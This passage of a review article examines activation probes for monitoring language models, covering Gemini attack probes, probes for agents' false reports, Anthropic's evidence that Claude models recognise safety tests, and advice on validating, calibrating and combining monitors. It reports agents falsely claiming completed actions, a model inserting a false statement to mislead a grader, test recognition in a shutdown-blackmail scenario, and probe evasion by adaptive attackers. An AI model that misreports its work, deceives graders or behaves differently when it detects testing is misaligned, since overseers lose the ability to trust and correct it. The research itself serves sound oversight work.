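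Multi-turn attacks remained difficult even though the training data included them. One of the older designs, which keeps the highest value of a running average, missed only 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Every rate reported for the harmless conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 of them, so a difference of three points may come from two conversations.

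The largest remaining gap is on attacks rewritten as stories, where the selected probe missed twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A language model had checked that the responses to these prompts were harmful, so the attacks hadn't simply become innocent fiction. Deliberate evasion can defeat probes, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

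One of the paper's probes has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't support the paper's claim that this probe outperforms all the language models tested. They fit better with its more modest claim that probes perform comparably at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The experiments also show that a developer can learn little from validation data that lack the relevant shifts. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Another of the 100 probes often did much better on the test data, but the validation results did not identify it.

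### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, because the probe takes little compute to run and the language model is better at detecting some kinds of attack. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The language model decides the cases in between.

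Having the probe send about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone, but the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. Kramár and colleagues found the best share by comparing results on the test data, so 8% may not be the best share for another developer. It is plausible that combining the two helps, because they fail on different inputs. Flash did better on multi-turn attacks and stories, while the probe did better on long attacks and known jailbreaks.

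The cascade can't correct a confident mistake by the probe. Suppose the thresholds are −2 and 2. A disguised attack that scores −1 goes to the language model, which may recognise it, but one that scores −3 is never sent to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues report that this work informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They call the deployment successful, but this is Google's own assessment, and the figures above come from prepared test data, not from the live monitor.

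Even a perfect input monitor would miss much of a model's behaviour. Gemini might refuse a request that the probe correctly flags, and an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can do something harmful after a harmless request. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

### False reports by agents

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on text that agents wrote. They gave nine models 477 tasks in simulated applications for email, shopping, payments and other everyday uses. Each task puts pressure on the agent, such as a corrupted file, a usage limit or an order from someone in authority, but still allows an honest report. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible threads.

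Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled the runs by comparing each agent's reports with the record of what it had seen and done. It distinguished falsification (a false claim about a fact, action or result) from concealment and equivocation. The labels don't show what the agent intended. They also depend heavily on one model, since Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the nine agents and wrote additional training dialogues for the probes.

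To get activations, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with open weights. They trained a linear probe for each kind of deception and scored each run by the probe's highest token score. The table gives the results on real runs by Gemini agents. Its last three columns show the share of deceptive runs caught at three false positive rates measured on neutral turns.

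| Target | Deceptive runs | Other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe missed 30 of the 37 falsified reports at the strictest threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.979. That AUROC means the average falsified run scored above all but about six of the 295 other runs. Those six hardly affect the AUROC, but a monitor that must avoid false alarms needs a threshold above most of them, and many deceptive runs fall below that threshold. The 56.8% is also imprecise because there were only 37 positive runs, and a larger sample could plausibly give anything from about 40% to 70%.

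The false positive rates are also less strict than they look, because they are per turn, and any of the 16 turns in an average run could raise a false alarm.

The combined detector raises an alarm when any of the three probes passes its threshold. It caught a smaller share of deceptive runs at each rate, although nearly all of those runs contained falsification. The difference at 1% is negligible, since both detectors caught seven runs. The gaps at 2% and 5% are larger, probably because three probes produce more false alarms than one, so each needs a higher threshold.

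These results don't show that a probe can detect an agent's hidden intentions. The probe read GLM's activations while GLM processed Gemini's transcript, so it had no access to anything that Gemini represented but didn't write down. GLM's activations could still reflect a contradiction between a report and earlier tool results. A language model that reads the transcript and answers in words might do as well, so without a text-only baseline it is unclear what the activations add. One practical advantage is that developers can use this method on agents whose activations are unavailable.

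The score is the highest over the whole run, including the false report itself, so the experiment measures detection, not prediction. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that early prediction would be hard. They reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority's notice at the start, this time delaying the notice. When it arrived at turn 2, the agent deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. Some of this drop is expected because they had selected tasks where deception had already occurred once. But if the timing of a message affects the outcome, a probe applied at the first turn lacks information relevant to predicting it.

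### Tests and deployment as two contexts

Developers collect most of their evidence about agents in tests. If a model can recognise a test, then testing and deployment are different contexts, and a reading from one may not hold in the other. Researchers at Anthropic looked for unspoken signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One copy describes an activation h in words. The other uses only this description to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error

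‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't need labels or a concept chosen in advance, but it requires two large models. The descriptions also contain made-up information. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, particularly when the same theme appeared at several nearby tokens.

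One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it wrote nothing in its reasoning about suspecting a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the descriptions for signs of test recognition. They flagged a response if at least one description showed such signs. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so they checked whether the measure changed in three situations where that belief should change.

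The first check compared tests with real use. In a sample of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the measure flagged 2 (4%), both of them conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of these 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. However, 2 positives in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14% in real use, so tests with rates just above 5% may not differ from real use.

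In the second check, they steered the model along a direction obtained from prompts that included a statement that it was being tested. Steering towards recognising the test raised the measure on all six tests, and steering away lowered it. This is better evidence because the prompts stayed the same and only the activations changed. It shows that the measure responds to this direction, though the direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the model's own situation.

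The third check made the tests more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. Across eleven tests, the measure stayed the same or fell, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together, the three checks are good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represents that it is in a test without saying so, but they don't measure how often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The checks also don't show how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. On coding or science tests, recognising the benchmark may not change the answer.

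### Why calm readings in a test are limited evidence

Suppose a perfect deception probe stays low throughout 1,000 independent test runs. The rate of deception in runs like these is then probably below 0.3%. But if the model recognised the tests and had no reason to deceive in them, the low readings would be accurate and still be weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. Improving the probe wouldn't help, because the problem is which contexts were sampled.

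A developer could try to exclude runs in which the model recognised the test, but a negative result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure doesn't rule out recognition. On the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model wrote that it was being tested. They attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But they found that even tokens right next to a written statement about being tested gave descriptions with no sign of it.

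A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. By OpenAI's account, tests can therefore be useful for ranking models even when the rates they give are wrong. The same may be true of probe readings, but OpenAI compared the models' behaviour, not their activations.

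A probe reading that suggests a problem during a test is more useful than one that doesn't, because developers can investigate the cause even if the model would behave differently in other contexts.

### What audits before release found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several such investigations from Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Like the measurements above, these are a company's reports about its own models.

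The clearest early warning came before unexpected switches of language. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The investigators later found the likely cause, which was training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer. In five transcripts with such a switch, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, and almost never to other foreign languages. But because all five transcripts ended in a switch, they can't show how often the same signal appears when the model goes on to answer in English.

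In another case, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, and a tool that the auditors had rigged returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so a monitor looking for signs of planned deception would have had nothing to flag beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A different method, which traces the influence of internal features on the output, supported their account that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool.

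One of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros (short programs that automate steps), but the model used one and added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions called this variable a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's written output never mentioned. The descriptions probably helped the auditors, but the auditors could also have found the false statement by comparing the code with the instructions.

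Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small experiment on Opus 4.6 to test whether an early internal state influences a later output. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation in the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is more direct evidence that an early state influences later output than the tool-use experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues, which steered the model throughout the run, because the steering here acted only before the answer began. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, though,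 so the effect may not carry over to less artificial situations.

### How the laboratories plan to use activations

Anthropic now gives activation monitoring high priority. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. The team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its text and finding the causes of such behaviour after it occurs.

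One reason to read activations is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He cites the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. He also says OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings are self-reported. They make reading activations more urgent, but they aren't evidence that activation monitors are reliable enough to replace written reasoning. Lindsey lists evaluating these monitors as work still to be done.

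Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues (December 2025), describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The Gemini probes fit this approach because their purpose is narrow and their errors can be counted.

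OpenAI's current alignment tests, as described in its post on GPT-6.2, score what models do, such as whether they bypass a restriction or hide an obstacle from the user. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of some OpenAI models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developers. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, including unfavourable ones, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

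## What a monitor must take into account

Google could count the errors of its cyberattack probes because it had decided in advance what counts as an attack, which kinds of prompt to test and how serious a false alarm is. A monitor that forecasts a model's own behaviour needs the same preparation. It also needs rules for how to treat a reading as the conversation continues, because the context in which the reading was taken soon changes.

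### Define the forecast before training

A developer who wants early warning of false reports by a customer-service agent could define the event as follows: the agent tells the customer an action succeeded, the tool's record shows that it failed, and the agent doesn't correct the statement before the conversation ends. "The agent will deceive someone" would be too vague to score. The developer could set the lead time as the next two replies and the population as English conversations of up to 20 turns with one version of the model and four named tools.

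The definition should also include timing. Zhang and colleagues record the turn of each misleading report and whether the agent later corrected it, and they treat a tool result as known to the agent only from the next turn. The developer must also decide whether the probe should predict this run or the distribution of possible runs, which Levy and colleagues treat as separate tasks. Labels are easiest to produce when a program can read them from the output. Ashok and May (2025) forecast behaviour of this kind in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, such as whether the model refuses or whether its answer follows a required format.

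A developer who tries many definitions after seeing the data will eventually find one that works by luck. If 20 useless probes each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Two people can check a definition by separately labeling the same conversations. If they often disagree, the developer should rewrite the definition before training anything.

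### Hold out whole contexts

A developer might have ten conversations of ten turns, each on a different topic, with the agent deceiving throughout five of them and never in the others. If the developer tests a probe on two turns from each conversation and trains it on the remaining 80, a probe that only recognises topics classifies all 20 test turns correctly, because the training data contained every topic with its label. If the developer instead holds out two whole conversations, their topics are new and the same probe does no better than chance.

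Randomly splitting questions between training and test sets can hide most of the difference between a weak detector and a strong one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) evaluates ways of detecting a model's false answers to questions about scientists. With a random split, a small neural network that read Llama's activations had an AUROC of 0.904, close to another method's 0.917. When the split kept all questions about each scientist together, the network scored 0.765 and the other method 0.908.

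Leakage of this kind can lower a score as well as raise it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses nearly identical pairs of examples with opposite labels. A probe trained on one member of a pair tended to give the other the same label, so its accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, compared with 56% when pairs were not split between the training and test sets. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the test set contained mirror images of training examples, and correcting this reduced accuracy from 84.5% to about 60%.

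Random splits aren't always misleading. For the error-detecting probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping related problems together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in all five models. But the developer has to run both splits to know whether the random one is misleading. A nearly perfect score is a reason to look for leakage or for differences in format between the two classes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.996 that fell to 0.730 once both classes were presented in the same way.

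*The Neighbour's Label* (2026) surveys 78 studies and finds that 22 didn't clearly specify the unit by which they split their data, so readers can't check whether examples from the same conversation appear in both the training and test sets. The studies are about predicting the next move in a dialogue and don't use probes, but the risk of overlap is the same whenever one conversation supplies many examples.

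For a conversation monitor, the developer should hold out topics, lengths, roles and sets of tools from training. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) offers a suitable procedure. It trains a probe on 134 families of related questions, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for all 135 families. It also includes eight predictors that use no hidden states. Each kind of change needs its own test, because a test on new topics doesn't cover longer conversations. Kramár and colleagues found the weakness of averaging probes only because they tested long prompts separately. The developer should consider the worst result across these tests as well as the average.

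Margins of error should also account for the grouping of turns into conversations, since 1,000 turns from 50 conversations provide less evidence than 1,000 separate conversations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

### Let each reading expire

A probe reading taken at turn three doesn't include the message that arrives at turn four, so the monitor should take a new reading at every turn, and again just before any action that the agent can't undo. For example, the software can hold a payment until the probe has read the latest activation. The monitor then needs only enough lead time to stop the payment.

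Developers can use held-out conversations to measure how long a reading stays useful. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, a probe catches 80% of false reports one reply ahead, 65% two replies ahead and 45% three replies ahead. A developer who needs 60% recall would let each reading expire after two replies. A reading should expire at once if the conversation introduces something the tests didn't cover, such as a new tool or a new role for the model.

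A probe's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the probe is being read too early. On one question-answering dataset, Ashok and May found that probes applied to the first quarter of the question's tokens did little better than guessing. Accuracy jumped near the last tokens, but the probes' confidence hardly changed.

### Ask reference questions about the topic

New readings don't help if the probe's direction has reversed. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, generic science questions would not have revealed the reversal, because it affected only questions about the conversation's topic. Reference questions therefore have to be about that topic and have known answers.

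To run the check, the software adds each question to a copy of the conversation and has the probe score both answers. The probe passes the question if the right answer scores higher. Suppose it normally passes 95% of such questions and the developer asks 20. If its errors are independent, it will pass 16 or fewer only 1.6% of the time, so a result that low suggests the probe has stopped working in this conversation. If the probe's scores had completely reversed, it would pass far fewer.

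Writing the questions takes a lot of work. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draft yes/no questions and rewrite them so that the opposite answer was true, then filtered them by hand. A service with thousands of topics can't do this for every conversation, but it could prepare questions for the topics with the most at stake and treat the rest as unchecked. There may be too few usable questions on topics where people dispute the answers, such as machine consciousness. The method also suits truth probes best. A probe for future refusals would need reference cases with known outcomes, which are harder to produce mid-conversation.

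Asking the model a question may alter its state, for example by changing the role it is playing, and Lampinen and colleagues couldn't rule this out. Using a copy keeps the questions out of the real conversation, but they can still affect what the check measures in the copy. A developer can estimate the effect by scoring the same later statement with and without an unrelated question before it.

### Count false alarms per conversation

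More readings also mean more chances for a false alarm. The figures in the next calculations are invented. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of 20 turns is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A probe's errors in one conversation usually aren't independent, because a topic that causes an error at one turn will often cause another at the next. The table shows three cases with the same average of 0.4 false flags per conversation.

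| Where the false flags fall | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Independently, 2% of turns in every conversation | 33% |
| Only in a tenth of conversations, where each turn has a 20% chance | 9.9% |
| At every turn of the same 2% of conversations | 2% |

If the monitor never flagged the same conversation twice, the share of conversations flagged would reach 40%. The rate per turn therefore doesn't determine the rate per conversation, which the developer has to measure on complete conversations.

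Suppose a monitor flags 2% of harmless conversations and catches 57% of real cases. In a million conversations with 1,000 real cases, it raises 570 true alarms and 19,980 false ones. Only 2.8% of its alarms are real, and at five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours. On test sets with equal numbers of real and harmless cases, like those of Tyagi and Heimersheim, 97% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The proportion of real cases affects the reviewers' workload without changing recall or the false positive rate.

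A developer should first set an acceptable false positive rate, then measure how many real cases the monitor catches at that rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) required monitors for agents to catch at least 80% of real cases at false positive rates of both 5% and 10%. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% at the 5% rate and 74% at the 10% rate. On another dataset, a looser threshold caught 81%, but its false positive rate was 11.4%, above the 10% limit.

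### Calibration and conformal prediction

A probe is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of the event, so that the event follows about 30% of scores of 0.3. If 60 of 100 held-out conversations with scores near 0.8 end in the event, the developer can convert 0.8 to 0.6 without retraining the probe, but this correction holds only for conversations like those 100.

Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the developer chooses and returns a set of possible labels. For a refusal probe, it could work as follows:

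1. Run the probe on 99 new requests and record whether the model refused each one.
2. For each request, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did.
3. For an error rate of 10%, sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For the next request, keep every label for which 1 − p is at most 0.7.

If the probe gives refusal a probability of 0.9, only "refuse" stays in the set. If it gives refusal 0.6 and compliance 0.4, both stay, so the set doesn't help predict whether the model will refuse.

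The guarantee requires the new request to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new request's value of s is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th value. Whenever it is no larger, the set contains the true label.

The same argument can be used to set an alarm threshold, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does for cameras. With 99 real cases and a target of at most 5% misses, the threshold is their fifth-lowest score. With fewer than 19 real cases, the method can meet the target only by raising an alarm every time, which is a serious drawback when misbehaviour is rare. The method also doesn't limit false alarms.

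Ashok and May applied these ideas to linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. If the probe is confident, the system returns the probe's forecast of the model's answer. Otherwise the model writes out its reasoning and answers as usual. On 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced the compute needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

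They describe the forecasts as having a provable guarantee, but their experiments use a different rule from the one above. They choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the confident forecasts on validation data are right. This rule is sensible but doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on new data. If only ten validation forecasts pass the threshold and nine are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required JSON format, accuracy on confident forecasts fell as low as 84%.

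The textbook method wouldn't guarantee the accuracy of confident forecasts either, because its error rate is an average over all cases. Suppose 80 of 100 prediction sets contain both labels and the other 20 contain only one. The 80 can't be wrong, so even if half of the 20 are wrong, the overall error rate is still 10%.

The probes also made few forecasts on some tasks. They made confident forecasts about refusal in 83% of cases on a dataset of malicious and harmless requests, but in only about 15% on one dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. They were no better than guessing at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong.

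A change of context removes the guarantee because the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the questions and the trained weights stay the same. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On one benchmark, the average across eight small models was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. It was 63.9% when only the numerical precision of the weights or the temperature (which controls how random the output is) differed.

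Their method uses output probabilities, which depend directly on temperature. A probe that reads the prompt's activations would return the same score at any temperature, so it might fail less badly, although the behaviour it predicts could still change. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious threshold, but this covers only the settings the developer has listed.

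Successive turns of a conversation aren't exchangeable either. Calibrating on whole conversations, using only the highest score from each, avoids this problem but doesn't protect against a change in topics or users.

### Check for unfamiliar inputs and updated models

The distance measure introduced earlier can flag activations unlike those in the training data. Before relying on it, a developer should test whether the distance is large in the held-out contexts where the probe fails. If it is, the monitor can send unfamiliar cases to a language model or a person. A small distance doesn't rule out concept shift, though.

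A check that flags any change can raise too many alarms. Shire and Kim compared several checks after model updates, counting an update as damaging if a probe's false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. A general test for a change in the scores of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates but passed only 54.3% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the damaging updates. The most useful check estimated the false positive rate from the average and spread of the probe's scores on stored harmless prompts. It caught 91.8% of the damaging updates and passed 89.8% of the others.

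For example, suppose scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. After an update, the average rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 ≈ 1.66 standard deviations above the average, so the monitor flags about 4.8% of harmless prompts and needs a new threshold.

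After repairing a probe's ranking, the developer still has to reset the threshold and measure recall again on labelled cases. Shire and Kim tested the kind of repair that Duan recommends, which maps new activations back to the old ones. With one way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Recall can also fall when the ranking changes little. In Duan's results for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014 over all updates, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

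Duan proposes revalidating probes by default after fine-tuning. Changes in the surrounding software should also prompt revalidation. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, one probe scored no better than chance when the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Correcting this changed both the score and the choice of layer.

Some probes still work after the model has been trained much further. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one probe design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from an early stage of a model's training to the end, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The developer can find out whether a probe still works only by testing it after the update.

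### Combine monitors that fail on different cases

An output monitor can compare an agent's report with its tool records, and a reasoning monitor can check what the model writes before it answers. Either could catch a case that the probe misses, but how much it helps depends on how often it misses the same cases as the probe. Suppose that a probe misses 43% of real cases and a reasoning monitor misses 40%. If their misses are independent, about 17% of real cases get past both. If the reasoning monitor misses only cases that the probe also misses, 40% get past both, which is just three percentage points better than the probe alone. If either monitor can raise an alarm, the combination also produces every false alarm that either would produce alone.

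*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested monitors on requests unlike those in the training data. A monitor that used only visible signals had an AUROC of 0.907, and one that used activations had 0.942. Combining the two gave 0.943, which barely improved on activations alone. In the Gemini experiments, combining the probe with the language model was more promising because they failed on different kinds of attack.

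A developer can measure how often monitors miss the same cases by running all of them on the same held-out real cases and counting those that every monitor misses. The developer should count separately for each kind of context, since one change may cause several monitors to fail at once. For example, if a long conversation leads a model to adopt a role in which a false claim counts as true, its activations, reasoning and answer may all be consistent with the claim. Checking the answer against outside records could still reveal the error.

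### A worked statement of assurance

Suppose the developer of the customer-service agent has done all this. The final test contains 400 conversations that end in an uncorrected false report and 20,000 that don't, all on topics absent from the training data. The monitor flags 228 of the first group in time and 400 of the second. With these invented results, the operator could claim:

> The monitor flags about 57% of conversations that lead to an uncorrected false report (95% interval: 52% to 62%), before the agent sends the report. It flags about 2% of other conversations. On the worst held-out topic, it caught 38% of false reports. These figures are for version 3 of this agent, in English conversations of up to 20 turns with its four current tools. They no longer apply if the model, the prompt format or the tools change, or if monthly checks of outcomes stop matching them.

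The operator can't claim that an unflagged conversation is safe. In the example of a million conversations, the monitor leaves 979,450 unflagged, and 430 of them contain a false report. The risk in an unflagged conversation is therefore 0.044%, compared with 0.1% before the reading. The monitor cuts the risk by a little more than half, but the risk is low mostly because false reports were already rare.

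If false reports became common, the lack of a flag would be much weaker evidence that a conversation contains none. If the agent made a false report in 10% of conversations, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, 4.6% of unflagged conversations would contain one, or about one in 22.

The statement doesn't cover other languages, longer conversations or attackers who adapt to the monitor, because the test included none of them. It also doesn't justify saying that the probe detects an intention to deceive, because the labels recorded only whether a report contradicted the tool's record. An agent that misread the record would receive the same label as one that lied.
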